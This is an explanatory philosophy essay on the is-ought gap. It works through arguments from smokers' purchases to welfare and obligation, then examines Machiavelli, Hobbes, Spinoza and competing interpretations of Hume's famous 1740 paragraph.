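# The is-ought gap: can values be derived from how people actually behave?

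## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

The is-ought gap is the apparent break between statements about how things are and statements about what is good or what ought to be done. Discussion of it usually starts from a paragraph of 1740 in which the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals pass from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. The gap causes most trouble where the facts concern people, since it is so natural to argue from what people do to what would be good for them. Take a man who buys a packet of cigarettes every day. Four statements about him are easy to run together:

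- Conduct: he buys cigarettes every day.
- Preference: he prefers buying them to going without.
- Welfare: smoking is good for him.
- Obligation: shops ought to sell them to him.

People do argue this way in published work. *War consumer surplus*, an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes a 2000 book sponsored by the World Bank and the World Health Organization. In that book, four authors wrote that smokers clearly benefit from smoking, "otherwise they would not pay to do it." The argument infers welfare from conduct without stating the intermediate step, that smokers prefer to smoke.

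A descriptive statement is about how things are, were or will be, including how people behave and what they believe. The statements about the man's conduct and his preference are descriptive. So is the statement that he thinks smoking is good for him, since someone could report that belief without sharing it. An evaluative statement is a judgment that something is good, bad, better or worse. The statement about the man's welfare, meaning how well his life goes for him, is evaluative. A normative statement is about what someone ought to do or has reason to do, like the statement about the shops. Many philosophers, including Soria Ruiz (2022) in *Good and Ought in Argumentation*, also use "normative" for evaluative statements, which is convenient when the difference does not matter.

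The difference between value terms and terms of obligation sometimes matters. Tappolet, in *The normativity of evaluative concepts*, points out that "permissible", "forbidden" and "obligatory" can be defined in terms of one another. The forbidden is what is not permissible, and the obligatory is what it is forbidden not to do. "Good", "bad" and "indifferent" are related in a similar way, but the two groups are less closely connected to each other. The English philosopher G. E. Moore held that one ought to do whatever has the best consequences. This may be true, but Tappolet notes that it is not a truism. Rudolf Carnap thought the difference was only one of wording, and took "killing is bad" to be the command "do not kill" in a misleading grammatical form.

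Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion cannot be false if all the premises are true. The philosopher Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, gives the example "Fritz is a bachelor, therefore Fritz has no wife." The premise entails the conclusion because of the meaning of "bachelor", not the form of the argument. "Obama is a Democrat, therefore Obama has no trousers" has the same form, but its premise does not entail its conclusion. To make the argument about Fritz valid by its form alone, one has to add the premise that no bachelor has a wife.

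An added premise that links facts to values is a bridge premise. *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* (Pigden, 1989) contains a clear example. "God commands that I do X" does not entail that I ought to do X. The conclusion follows if one adds that I ought to do whatever God commands, but that premise already looks like a moral principle. Anyone can link any two statements by writing "if the first, then the second", so what matters is whether the premise is true and what kind of statement it is.

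### From the purchase to the obligation

We can find out what a step lacks by looking for a plausible case in which the earlier statement is true and the later one false. The man might buy his daily packet for a housebound mother, or he might have resolved every morning for a year to walk past the shop. In either case the statement about his conduct is true but the statement about his preference is doubtful, so the step needs the premise that people buy what they themselves prefer. This premise is a claim about psychology, not yet about values, and smokers are awkward evidence for it. *When Health Policy and Empirical Evidence Collide* (Song, Brown and Glantz, 2014) describes smokers who try to constrain their own future choices by telling others they are giving up, or by making pacts to quit as a group, so that they will lose some standing if they light another cigarette.

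The premise also assumes that the buyer has a settled preference, which the purchase expresses. Song and colleagues cite an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. One group imagined receiving $1,000, then chose between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining another $1,000. A different group imagined receiving $2,000, then chose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both groups were therefore choosing between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people took the sure option when the choice was about gains and the gamble when it was about losses. We can't tell from the choices alone which option they "really" prefer.

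An economist may reply that a preference is just a ranking of options inferred from a person's choices, which economists call a revealed preference. Then buying something shows by definition that the buyer prefers it, at least if their choices are consistent. But "he prefers cigarettes" now adds very little to "he buys cigarettes", so we need a new reason to think that preferences in this sense matter to a person's good.

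The next step, from preference to welfare, needs the premise that what people prefer is good for them. Some writers state it explicitly. *Consumer Surplus in the FDA's Tobacco Regulations*, from the Reason Foundation, an American free-market group, says that "an adult's benefits are subjective and cannot be appraised by anybody else." But Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, observe that people do not always prefer what is in their own interest, and that false beliefs may lead them to prefer what is worse for them even when they are thinking only of themselves. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch gives the example of a mildly hungry woman who knowingly chooses to stay hungry by giving her sandwich to a starving stranger. Hersch's smoker, who is closer to the man at the counter, correctly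 judges that smoking is bad for her but continues from weakness of will.

A good deal of money can depend on this premise. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed graphic warnings on cigarette packets and had to compare their costs with their benefits. Levy, Norton and Smith (2016) report in *Tobacco Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that the agency expected people who smoked less because of the warnings to gain in health but lose some enjoyment. It measured this loss as lost consumer surplus, the difference between what a buyer would be willing to pay and the price. The agency first proposed to halve the health benefits to account for the loss. In the final version of 2011, the deduction ranged from 10 to 93 percent.

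Those two figures differ because the agency varied its assumption about how much of the lost surplus ought to count, not because it discovered anything about what smokers buy. That assumption depended on how rational the agency took smokers to be. Levy and colleagues note that if smokers were fully informed and rational, no measure that reduced their smoking could make them better off. By 2015, Frank Chaloupka, one of the four authors who had written in 2000 that smokers would not otherwise pay, was arguing alongside two colleagues that the FDA should count no lost pleasure at all.

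Whether smokers know the risks and whether they plan ahead are at least partly factual questions, which research can help answer. But even if the man knew everything relevant and reasoned without error, we would still need the premise that what an informed and rational person prefers is good for that person. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends a premise of this kind on the ground that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, rejects it even for informed and rational preferences. This disagreement is about what makes a life go well, and more data about the tobacco trade would not resolve it.

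Suppose smoking is good for the man, perhaps because he is old and it is his main remaining pleasure. It still doesn't follow that shops ought to sell him tobacco. That would also require the premise that shops ought to sell people what is good for them, which is false without qualification. An antibiotic may be good for him too, but a grocer ought not to sell it to him without a prescription. The harm to other people's lungs may also count against selling him tobacco. So the premise needs the qualification that nothing more important counts against the sale, and what is more important is itself a normative question.

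Two people's legal position can differ even when their conduct, preferences and welfare are the same. According to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024), from 1 January 2027 it will be illegal for British shops to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, even after they turn 18. Two customers could have the same habit, tastes and health but be born a day apart, one on 31 December 2008 and the other on 1 January 2009. A shop could then legally sell tobacco only to the older one. But the statement that the law forbids a sale is also descriptive, so it doesn't close the is-ought gap. People can still argue about whether Parliament ought to have passed the law.

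One can also derive the obligation without any claim about welfare. Someone who thinks smoking is terrible for the man may still hold that adults ought to be free to buy what they choose. Hersch mentions a political version, in which a democratic government ought to enact the will of the people and so has a reason to satisfy their preferences whether or not this does them good. This kind of argument is shorter and may appeal more to people who distrust official judgements about how others should live. It still needs a bridge premise, but one about liberty or democracy rather than welfare.

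### Logic, meaning and knowledge

So far the fault has been one of missing premises. Three questions lie behind it: whether facts entail values, whether value words can be defined in factual terms, and whether facts can be evidence for values. Philosophers have sometimes confused such questions. Moore coined the phrase "naturalistic fallacy", which, according to PhilPapers' *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, has been used for separate claims about definitions, properties and inference.

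The question of logic concerns what follows from the form of an argument alone. Hume's law is the thesis that no set of purely descriptive premises entails a normative conclusion. Logicians have had to restate it to exclude some trick inferences, but nobody thinks such a trick could derive the duties of shopkeepers from the man's purchases. Hume's law shows less about values than it seems to. Pigden, in *Naturalism*, draws a comparison with hedgehogs. Logic alone yields no substantial conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that never mention them, because a valid argument does not bring in new subject matter. Yet no one infers that hedgehogs lie outside the world of fact. The gap between "is" and "ought" may, for all that logic shows, be an instance of the same general point.

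The question of meaning is whether anyone can define a word like "good" in descriptive terms. If "good for him" simply meant "what he prefers", the bridge premise between preference and welfare would be true by definition, as it is that no bachelor has a wife. The argument would still not be valid by its form, because a definition is a further premise. A "no" to the question of logic therefore doesn't settle the question of meaning. "Hedgehog" and the zoologist's name for the animal are synonyms, as Pigden notes, but logic alone doesn't let you infer one from the other. The two questions are separate only if the meanings of words are kept out of the logic. Someone who counts every inference like the one about Fritz as a matter of logic has combined them, and will have to settle the definitions before saying whether facts entail values.

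The proposed definition does not look promising, because someone who understands all the words might seriously ask "He prefers smoking, but is it good for him?" but not "He is unmarried, but is he a bachelor?" Still, two terms can differ in meaning and stand for the same thing. "Water" and "H2O" do, and people used the first long before chemists had the second. Pigden argues that "good" might likewise stand for some natural property, even if no definition of the word says so. Investigation would have to establish the identity, and he doubts that it could get far unless "good" already has some descriptive content to guide it.

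Most of what people know about the world is not strictly entailed by what they have observed. In *What kind of is-ought gap is there*, Magnus and Mandle (2014) borrow an example from the philosopher of science John Norton, in which a chemist melts one sample of bismuth and infers the melting point of bismuth in general, but would not do the same with a lump of wax. The inference about bismuth is a good one, even though it could fail without any contradiction.

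Magnus and Mandle think some inferences to an "ought" can be read in two ways, such as "The weather is gorgeous, so we ought to go on a picnic." We can read the speaker as relying on an unstated premise, that fine weather is a reason for a picnic, or as making a reasonable inference that falls short of proof and needs no such premise. They think logic does not force either reading, and that the choice is a practical one about how best to lay out the reasoning.

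The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whom they are answering, would say that the value is still there, hidden in an assumption about what makes a piece of moral reasoning good. This objection has some merit. A chemist can explain why it is safer to generalize from a sample of bismuth than from a sample of wax, since bismuth is an element and wax a variable mixture, and can test that explanation by further experiment. But checking whether purchases are a safe guide to welfare requires some independent idea of welfare.

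The philosopher Daniel Hausman accepts this. According to Hersch, Hausman proposes that a person's choices are evidence of what is good for them if the person has true beliefs about the options, judges their own good competently, and chooses with that good as their aim. To tell when these conditions hold, Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse, so he needs no grand theory of welfare. The daily purchase would then be some evidence that cigarettes are good for the man, provided he knows how hard it is to quit, can weigh illness at seventy against pleasure at forty, and is not buying out of a habit he wishes he didn't have.

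Hersch objects that the same platitudes would equally support other measures, such as life-satisfaction surveys or life expectancy, and give no reason to trust purchases over those measures when they conflict. Sarch (2015) adds that no one has yet shown self-interested preferences to be reliable enough for the way economists use them. These objections concern the strength of the evidence. Conduct could still be evidence of value, and neither a gap in logic nor a failed definition would rule that out. But it counts as evidence only if the observer already accepts some values, however modest.

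### Why conduct is a special kind of fact

Unlike a stone rolling down a hill, an agent aims at things and can fail by the standard of its own aims. A man who goes out for cigarettes and comes home with the wrong brand has made a mistake, and a description of what happened would be worse if it left that out. Agents also judge themselves. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke*, which reports an American survey from 2014, found high levels of regret among smokers. Some conduct cannot even be described without mentioning rules. In an example of Pigden's, if Carlsen has put Anand in check, then Anand ought to move his king, block the attack or take the attacking piece.

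So a description of people seems to contain values before anyone has added a bridge premise. Pigden answers that the "ought" here is qualified, "according to the rules of chess", and that one can report what the rules require without holding that anybody has reason to play. By the same reasoning, the smoker's regret would be a fact about the standards he happens to hold. It is harder to say whether every such "ought" is only a report, or whether some standards bind anyone who acts at all.

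## Machiavelli and the appeal to how people actually live (1513)

Machiavelli's way of arguing is easiest to understand as a break from Aristotle's. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle argues that one standard applies to everybody because of what human beings are. He notes that nearly everyone calls the highest good "happiness" but that people disagree about what happiness is. To settle this, he asks whether human beings have a function, meaning a characteristic activity, as carpenters and flute-players do. He rules out merely staying alive, which plants also do, and perceiving things, which horses and oxen also do. That leaves activity guided by reason. The function of a lyre-player is to play the lyre, and a good lyre-player plays it well. By the same reasoning, the good for a human being is to carry on rational activity well, with the appropriate virtues,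 over a complete life.

Castiglia and Cohen, in *Nicomachean Ethics 1.7 (The Human Function)*, state the general rule behind this: if things of a certain kind have a function, then well-being for one of them is performing that function as well as possible. Given this rule, a description of human nature already supplies a standard, just as knowing what a knife is for is enough to tell that a blunt one is bad. But the rule is a bridge premise, and it can be doubted. Playing well makes someone a good lyre-player, but it may not be good for him if it wears out his hands. Aristotle's choice of function is also doubtful. If our function is whatever humans do and other animals don't, then it could just as well be forging signatures. Modern Aristotelians have tried to answer both objections.

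Aristotle based his ethical standard on a goal he believed human nature contains, not on how most people live. He thought most people miss that goal, calling them "quite slavish in their tastes" and saying they preferred a life fit for cattle. He also wanted his students to have had a good upbringing before they heard lectures on ethics, so he wasn't trying to argue anyone into ethics from neutral facts. Machiavelli also wrote about human nature, but he left out the built-in goal.

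### Chapter 15: being good among people who are not

Niccolò Machiavelli had watched rulers at close range. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Niccolò Machiavelli*, he served the republic of Florence as an official and diplomat from 1498 until the Medici family overthrew it in 1512. The new regime dismissed him, then imprisoned and tortured him on a mistaken suspicion of conspiracy. He wrote *The Prince*, a short book of advice to rulers, on his farm at the end of 1513, and it was published after his death, in 1532. Such books were an established genre, and they usually told rulers that virtue would bring them a long and peaceful reign.

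In chapter 15 Machiavelli announces that he will depart from this. A fairly literal translation of the chapter, *Of Those Things for Which Men And Especially Princes Are Praised or Blamed*, has him going straight to "the effectual truth of the thing" and leaving imagination aside. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many writers have imagined states that nobody has ever seen, and people live very differently from how they should live.
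2. A prince has to live among many people who are not good.
3. Anyone who insists on being good in every respect among such people comes to ruin.
4. So a prince who wants to maintain himself must learn "to be able not to be good", and use this ability when he needs it.

When Machiavelli writes of the distance between how people live and how they should live, he means that their conduct falls short of a standard. This is different from the is-ought gap, which would remain even if everyone met the standard. Machiavelli also does not reject the ordinary standard. He says everyone will agree that it would be praiseworthy for a prince to have all the qualities people consider good.

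Machiavelli's claim that goodness leads to ruin is factual, and he supports it with examples. A generous prince runs out of money, taxes his subjects heavily and ends up hated. The Roman general Scipio was so lenient that his army in Spain rebelled, while Hannibal's cruelty held together a much more mixed force. But Scipio's case doesn't quite fit the claim. In the Standard Ebooks translation, Machiavelli adds that because the Senate controlled Scipio, his fault stayed hidden and even contributed to his glory. Whether goodness ruins someone seems to depend on the institutions around them, so Machiavelli has shown at most that goodness often leads to ruin.

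Even if Machiavelli is right, his "must" applies only to a prince who "wants to maintain himself". The wickedness of other people enters the argument as a fact about the consequences of the prince's actions. By observing princes, we can learn that most of them want to keep their states and how some of them manage it, but not whether keeping a state is worth what it takes.

Machiavelli recognized that a ruler could give up power rather than do evil to keep it. In *The Originality of Machiavelli*, Isaiah Berlin, a twentieth-century historian of ideas, quotes a passage from the *Discourses*, Machiavelli's longer book on republics. It concerns Philip of Macedon, who moved whole populations from province to province "as herdsmen transfer their herds". Machiavelli calls such methods very cruel and says that any man ought to live as a private citizen rather than be a king who uses them. He says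 that only a ruler who rejects private life and wishes to maintain himself has to do evil.

Machiavelli gives another argument in chapter 15, which might seem to need no such end. He says that a prince cannot have all the good qualities because "human conditions do not permit it". If nobody is obliged to do what they can't do, then facts about human limits do rule out some obligations. But that premise is itself a principle about obligation, and it can only cancel duties, never create a duty to deceive. Nor is it really impossible for the prince to be good, since he could keep every promise he made and lose his throne. He can't be wholly good *and* keep the state, so the argument still depends on whether he ought to keep it.

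### From ends to means

Means-end reasoning can look like a proper route from fact to "ought". A prince intends to keep his state, and he will keep it only by breaking a treaty, so he ought to break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) discusses a bloodier case, in which someone intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Suppose that rationality imposes this rule:

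> If you intend an end, and believe you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, then you ought to intend that means.

The two conditions are facts about the man's mind. Together with the rule, they entail that he ought to intend the killing, which is hard to believe. A person can't give himself a duty to commit murder just by forming an ambition. John Broome and other philosophers have therefore proposed a rule in which the "ought" covers the whole conditional:

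> You ought to see to it that, if you intend an end and believe you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, you intend that means.

*E* stands for intending the end, *B* for the belief, *M* for intending the means and *O* for "it ought to be that". The original rule is (*E* and *B*) → *O*(*M*), and Broome's is *O*((*E* and *B*) → *M*). Given *E* and *B*, *O*(*M*) follows from the original rule but not from Broome's, because the man can comply with Broome's by giving up the ambition.

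He could also comply by dropping the belief that the killing is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* raises this as an objection, since giving up the belief seems less rational than giving up the end or taking the means. Machiavelli would surely have agreed. A prince who persuades himself that his neighbours are honest, because he wants to keep both his throne and a clear conscience, makes the same mistake as the writers who imagined perfect republics. The objection does not rule out giving up the end, so he could still comply by abdicating.

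The case is different if the prince *ought* to keep his state, rather than merely intending to. Plausibly, though philosophers dispute this, someone who ought to achieve an end also ought to take any means necessary to it. Here the "ought" in the conclusion comes from an "ought" in the premises, so no value has been derived from facts alone. We can also reason from the wrongness of the means to the conclusion that we ought not to pursue the end. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a college can improve its policy only if someone kills an old don who votes against every change. One sensible response is that this is a strong reason not to improve the policy. By the same reasoning, if only a massacre will save a prince's throne, perhaps he ought not to keep it.

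### Chapter 18: promises to people who break theirs

In chapter 18 Machiavelli grants that everyone praises a prince who keeps his word, but reports that, in his experience, the princes who did great things cared little about keeping theirs. He concludes that a wise ruler cannot and ought not to keep a promise when keeping it would harm him and his reasons for making it no longer apply. "If men were entirely good this precept would not hold," he says in the Standard Ebooks translation, but since they are bad and won't keep faith with you, you are "not bound to observe it with them."

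Part of this repeats the reasoning of chapter 15. Other people will break their promises, so a prince who wants to keep his state must be ready to break his own. But "not bound" also suggests an argument from fairness, that we owe good faith only to people who would show it to us. On that reading, the conduct of others helps the prince predict what will happen and also releases him from an obligation. He can observe whether the other party is faithless, but he needs a moral principle to conclude that faithlessness cancels a promise.

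The principle would also excuse less than Machiavelli wants. His model deceiver is Pope Alexander VI, who swore great oaths, kept none of them and always found someone to believe him. Machiavelli says this worked because people are gullible. But those who believed the pope may have been honest themselves, in which case a rule that permits breaking faith with the faithless would not excuse deceiving them.

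The remark about entirely good men is puzzling if all that matters is the prince's advantage, since a liar would do even better if everyone else were honest. It makes sense if Machiavelli is asking what the prince *needs* to do, because among honest neighbours he could keep both his word and his state. Machiavelli also tells him to stay with the good when he can and do evil only when he has to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the historian Quentin Skinner takes this to mean that Machiavelli prefers ordinary morality, other things being equal. If so, Machiavelli values both honesty and keeping the state, but ranks the state higher. How badly other people behave determines how often the two conflict, but it doesn't determine which ought to take priority.

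### Berlin: one morality against another

Readers have never agreed about what Machiavelli was doing. Leo Strauss called him a teacher of evil, and Rousseau thought he was exposing princes to their subjects. In the early and middle twentieth century, many scholars saw him as a scientist of politics who separated the facts of power from judgements of value, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this view has largely fallen out of favour. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce held that Machiavelli had separated politics from morals.

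Berlin thinks Croce is mistaken to treat Machiavelli's advice as a set of technical instructions, "if you want this, do that", which leave open whether "this" is worth having. *The Originality of Machiavelli* argues that Machiavelli had no doubt what was worth having. He wanted a strong, well-governed community like the Roman Republic, whose citizens had courage, discipline and public spirit. These are moral values, and people have died for them. They belong to a pagan morality that competes with the Christian morality of mercy, humility and care for one's own soul. Berlin traces the pagan morality to the Greek city-state and to Aristotle, who thought that people are made by nature to live in communities and find their good there. So Machiavelli may have kept more of Aristotle than his contempt for imaginary republics suggests.

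Berlin has good evidence. Machiavelli wrote to a friend that he loved his native city more than his own soul. He also denied glory to Agathocles, a tyrant of Syracuse who gained power by murder and kept it, because the cruelty went beyond what was needed. A pure technician would have had no reason to criticize Agathocles, since his methods worked.

A passage in chapter 17 fits Berlin's reading less well. Machiavelli calls Cesare Borgia, whose cruelty brought peace to the Romagna, "much more merciful" than the Florentines, who let Pistoia be destroyed to avoid seeming cruel. He reasons that a few executions hurt only individuals, while disorder hurts everyone. Here he defends cruelty in the name of mercy, which is also a Christian value, so the two moralities are perhaps not as separate as Berlin makes them.

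Berlin's reading changes the role of the facts in the argument. They show that a ruler can't practise all the Christian virtues and also build a new Rome, so he has to choose. This is important, but it doesn't determine which he should choose, and Berlin thinks no common standard could settle the matter. Machiavelli himself was untroubled. According to Berlin, he believed that people naturally crave a great and secure state, and that history proves it.

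That belief is an attempt to derive the goal from observation after all. As a claim about what everyone wants, it is false, because there have been hermits and martyrs. Machiavelli, as Berlin reads him, tells such people only to keep out of politics. If he sets them aside as abnormal, he needs some idea of a normal or healthy human life, and he can't get one by counting how many people live a certain way. Aristotle had rejected the majority's view in much the same way.

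### Hobbes and Spinoza

Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) starts from self-preservation, a goal that is harder to reject than Machiavelli's. Almost everyone fears death, and people who live without a government have good reason to. Hobbes defines a law of nature as a rule, discovered by reason, that forbids a person to do what would destroy his own life. From this he derives requirements to seek peace and keep agreements. He also closely repeats Machiavelli's warning, saying that a man who kept all his promises where nobody else did would become prey to others and ruin himself. But his remedy is a government strong enough to punish people who break their agreements, so that everyone else can safely keep theirs.

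Hobbes admits that these rules are not strictly laws unless we think of them as God's commands. In themselves, they are conclusions about what keeps people alive. They are therefore hypothetical requirements too, but they apply to nearly everyone because nearly everyone wants to live. They don't apply to a martyr who would rather die than deny his faith. Even if everyone wanted to live, it would not follow that everyone ought to live.

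Baruch Spinoza's *A Political Treatise*, unfinished when he died in 1677, opens with a complaint very like Machiavelli's, that philosophers think of people "not as they are, but as they themselves would like them to be". As a result, he says, they have written satire instead of ethics and have never produced a usable theory of politics. He proposes to treat love, envy and anger as properties of human nature, just as heat and storms are properties of the atmosphere, and to understand them without mocking or lamenting them. But knowing about storms helps us decide what to do only if we want to protect something from them.

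Spinoza judges politics by the safety of the state. When he writes that "the virtue of a state is its security," he is making a value judgment, not describing human passions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Benedict de Spinoza* also takes security to be his basic political value, and adds that he agreed with Hobbes that politics does little more than save people from chaos. Like Machiavelli, Spinoza thinks it foolish for a state to depend on anyone's good faith. But Machiavelli teaches the prince when to break his word, while Spinoza wants to arrange public offices so that officials can't act treacherously, whether reason or passion moves them.

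## Hume's paragraph on "is" and "ought" (1740)

Hobbes and Spinoza both argued from human passions to rules for living together, as though reason could work out the rules much like a theorem. Hume complained that writers on morals leave out a step. His complaint is the last paragraph of *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the first section of Book 3 of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, published in 1740.

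### The paragraph, sentence by sentence

Hume modestly introduces the paragraph as an observation he "cannot forbear adding" to his earlier arguments. He writes that every moral system he has met starts in the ordinary way, by proving that God exists or by making "observations concerning human affairs", in sentences built on "is" and "is not". Then, to his surprise, every sentence contains an "ought" or an "ought not".

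Hume calls the change from "is" to "ought" "imperceptible" but "of the last consequence", meaning of the greatest importance. He doesn't explain why readers miss it, but grammar is surely part of the reason. Someone who writes that children are helpless, that parents are their protectors and that children ought to obey their parents appears to be continuing a single list.

In the fourth sentence he says that since "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", an author should point it out and explain it. The author should also explain how the new relation can be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it", which to Hume "seems altogether inconceivable". He says authors seldom do this, so in the last sentence he recommends it to readers. He is confident that it would "subvert all the vulgar systems of morality", meaning the ones in common use, and show that the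 difference between virtue and vice does not rest merely on relations between objects, and that reason does not perceive it.

Hume gives an example of the fault in an earlier footnote, where he criticises "a late author", whom Botwinick, in *Hume on Is-Ought*, identifies as William Wollaston. Wollaston held that wrong acts are wrong because they amount to false statements. On this view, a thief who uses someone else's goods in effect declares that they are his. Hume objects that this gives no reason why falsehood is wrong, and that nobody can call the goods someone else's without already assuming rules about property. He adds that a man who shut the windows before going to bed with his neighbour's wife would deceive nobody, and so by Wollaston's test would do nothing wrong.

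In the same footnote, Hume considers an argument from how people usually behave. An ungrateful man might mislead others, because people are generally grateful and anyone who sees him harm somebody will infer that he owes that person nothing. Hume doubts that people are so reliably grateful. Even if they were, he asks, why should an exception to a general rule be criminal just because it is an exception? In the next section of the *Treatise*, he points out that heroic virtue is as unusual as brutal barbarity, so we can't identify virtue by what is usual.

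### The motivation argument

Hume's predecessors disagreed about how anyone comes to know right from wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, Hobbes, John Locke and Samuel Clarke thought that reason discovers it. Lord Shaftesbury and Francis Hutcheson credited a moral sense, a capacity to respond to characters and actions with approval or disapproval. Hume sided with them, and most of the section consists of arguments against reason. One of these concerns motives:

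1. Moral judgements move people to act, or stop them from acting.
2. Reason alone never does this.
3. So moral judgements are not conclusions of reason.

Hume bases the first premise on common experience, in which a sense of duty drives people to some actions and the thought of injustice deters them from others. The second premise rests on his view that reason only discovers what is true or false. I can use reason to work out that a fruit is sweet and how to reach it, but I won't try to get it unless I want something sweet. Pigden, in *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*, gives the example of a reformed smoker who refuses a cigarette and thinks reason alone has stopped her. On Hume's view, she refuses because she believes that smoking can kill and has a calm desire to go on living.

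But reason does help to move the smoker, given that desire. The second premise is plausible only because of the word "alone", so the argument works only if moral judgements can move people by themselves, without any prior concern for doing right. Common experience doesn't show that they can, since most people who act from duty already care about it. Hume remarks, against his opponents, that it is "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it".

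One reply is that someone unmoved by morality isn't really making moral judgements. Qu, in *Laying Down Hume's Law*, attributes this view to Hume and gives the example of a sociopath who repeats "murdering is wrong" with no more feeling than if he were saying that the floor is creaky. This reply saves the first premise by stipulating what counts as a moral judgement, and a defender of reason need not accept the stipulation. Pigden concludes that, as far as this argument goes, those who base morals on reason can "rest easy". He also thinks the is-ought paragraph doesn't depend on this argument.

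### The sapling and the murder

Hume next argues that there is nothing moral for us to discover by reason. He says that we use the understanding only to compare ideas and to infer matters of fact. If we discover vice this way, it must be either a relation between things or a fact about them.

Some philosophers held that morality could be proved with the certainty of geometry, which would make it a matter of relations. Hume counts only four relations that allow such proof: resemblance, contrariety, degrees of a quality, and proportions of quantity or number. All four also hold between inanimate objects. He imagines an oak that drops a seed, from which a sapling grows until it overtops and destroys the parent tree. The oak caused the sapling to exist and the sapling caused the oak's destruction. The same relations hold when a child murders a parent, but nobody thinks the sapling is guilty.

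Hume expects the objection that a tree has no will. He answers that the murderer's will only causes the killing, as the laws of matter cause the sapling's growth, and that the relations are the same in both cases. This seems too quick, because a son who knows whom he is killing, and means to do it, stands in a relation to his father that no sapling has to an oak. But Hume also requires his opponents to prove that the relation they name would influence every well-disposed mind, however different from ours. It is much harder to see how anyone could prove that just by examining the relation.

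His other case is incest, which people condemn in human beings but not in animals, though the act and the family relations are the same. If someone answers that animals cannot reason well enough to see that it is wrong, Hume replies that the wrong must exist before anyone can discover it by reason. Ignorance might excuse the animals, but on his opponents' theory their conduct would still be wrong.

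Hume then considers whether vice is a matter of fact, and asks the reader to examine a wilful murder "in all lights". He says the reader will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice. "The vice entirely escapes you, as long as you consider the object." You find it only when you look within yourself and find a feeling of disapproval. He compares virtue and vice to colours and sounds, which the science of his day placed in the mind of the perceiver. On this view, a complete description of the murder could leave out that it was wrong.

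But the feeling of disapproval is also a fact. Hume writes that in calling an action vicious "you mean nothing" except that, given your nature, you feel blame when you contemplate it. If that is what the word means, a report of someone's feelings seems to be enough to establish that the action is vicious. This makes the next paragraph puzzling, because in it Hume finds it inconceivable that an "ought" could follow from an "is".

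### What Hume meant

Qu writes that until the mid-twentieth century, the standard reading was that Hume ruled out inferring an "ought" from an "is", though most who read him this way have taken him to rule out only logical deductions. In 1959 the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that Hume was setting a challenge which he went on to meet. Botwinick explains that earlier readers had taken "seems altogether inconceivable" as irony and "deduction" as strict entailment, whereas MacIntyre took "seems" literally and "deduction" to cover any kind of inference. On his reading, one can infer an "ought" from facts about what people want, for instance that an action serves what they agree to be their common interest. One needn't add that people ought to serve the common interest, because MacIntyre thought that for Hume such agreement is part of what "ought" means.

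MacIntyre's best evidence was how Hume himself argued about morals. According to Aimatsu, MacIntyre called Hume the first person to break Hume's law. Qu discusses an example from Hume's later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, which condemns the "monkish virtues" of celibacy, fasting, penance and self-denial as vices because they neither benefit nor please anyone. Some scholars answer that Hume was only describing how people judge. Qu finds this unconvincing because many people at the time considered humility a virtue, and Hume was plainly telling them to reconsider.

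Qu prefers a reply that the philosopher W. D. Hudson made in 1964. The argument about monks has an unstated moral premise, that qualities which are harmful and disagreeable to their possessor and to others are vices, so Hume has not broken his own law. MacIntyre had foreseen this reply and objected that such a premise could only be a compressed definition. But a definition doesn't need experiments to establish it, and Qu points out that Hume claims to have reached the premise by the "experimental method", comparing the qualities that people praise with those they blame, and admits some diffidence about the result.

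One objection to this defence is that if Hume learned his moral premise by observing praise and blame, he derived it from facts about behaviour. Qu answers that the observations support the premise only if people are generally right about morals, which is itself a moral claim. He concedes that the process has to stop at some claim with no further argument for it, perhaps that a certain feeling is morally relevant.

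Qu thinks MacIntyre was right that "deduction" covered inference in general in the eighteenth century, and Hume elsewhere writes of "deducing general maxims from a comparison of particular instances". But Qu draws the opposite conclusion, that Hume ruled out probable arguments from "is" to "ought" as well as strict proofs. He takes "seems" to be ironic, since elsewhere Hume writes that a thing "seems evident" when he means that it is evident. He compares the request for a reason to Hume's challenge to his opponents to produce the reasoning behind induction (the step from observed cases to unobserved ones), a challenge Hume thought nobody could meet. He also doubts that one can "subvert" a system merely by asking its author to fill in a step.

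Pigden thinks Hume is making a narrower point about logic. Hume says that "ought" replaces the usual "copulations" of propositions, and "copula" was the logicians' name for the "is" that joins subject to predicate. Logicians of the period held that a valid conclusion contains nothing that is missing from the premises, a doctrine Pigden found in the lectures of Colin Drummond, who taught Hume logic at Edinburgh. So if "ought" appears only in the conclusion, the argument is not formally valid.

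On this reading, it is hard to see why the paragraph should subvert anything, since an author can add the missing premise. Pigden, in *Snare's Puzzle/Hume's Purpose*, credits the philosopher Frank Snare with this difficulty. He answers that Hume was targeting people who thought morality could be demonstrated, that is, deduced from self-evident truths. By the end of the section, Hume believes he has shown that no substantive moral truth is self-evident. Someone might still hope to deduce morals from nonmoral self-evident truths about God or human nature, but the is-ought paragraph rules out such a deduction.

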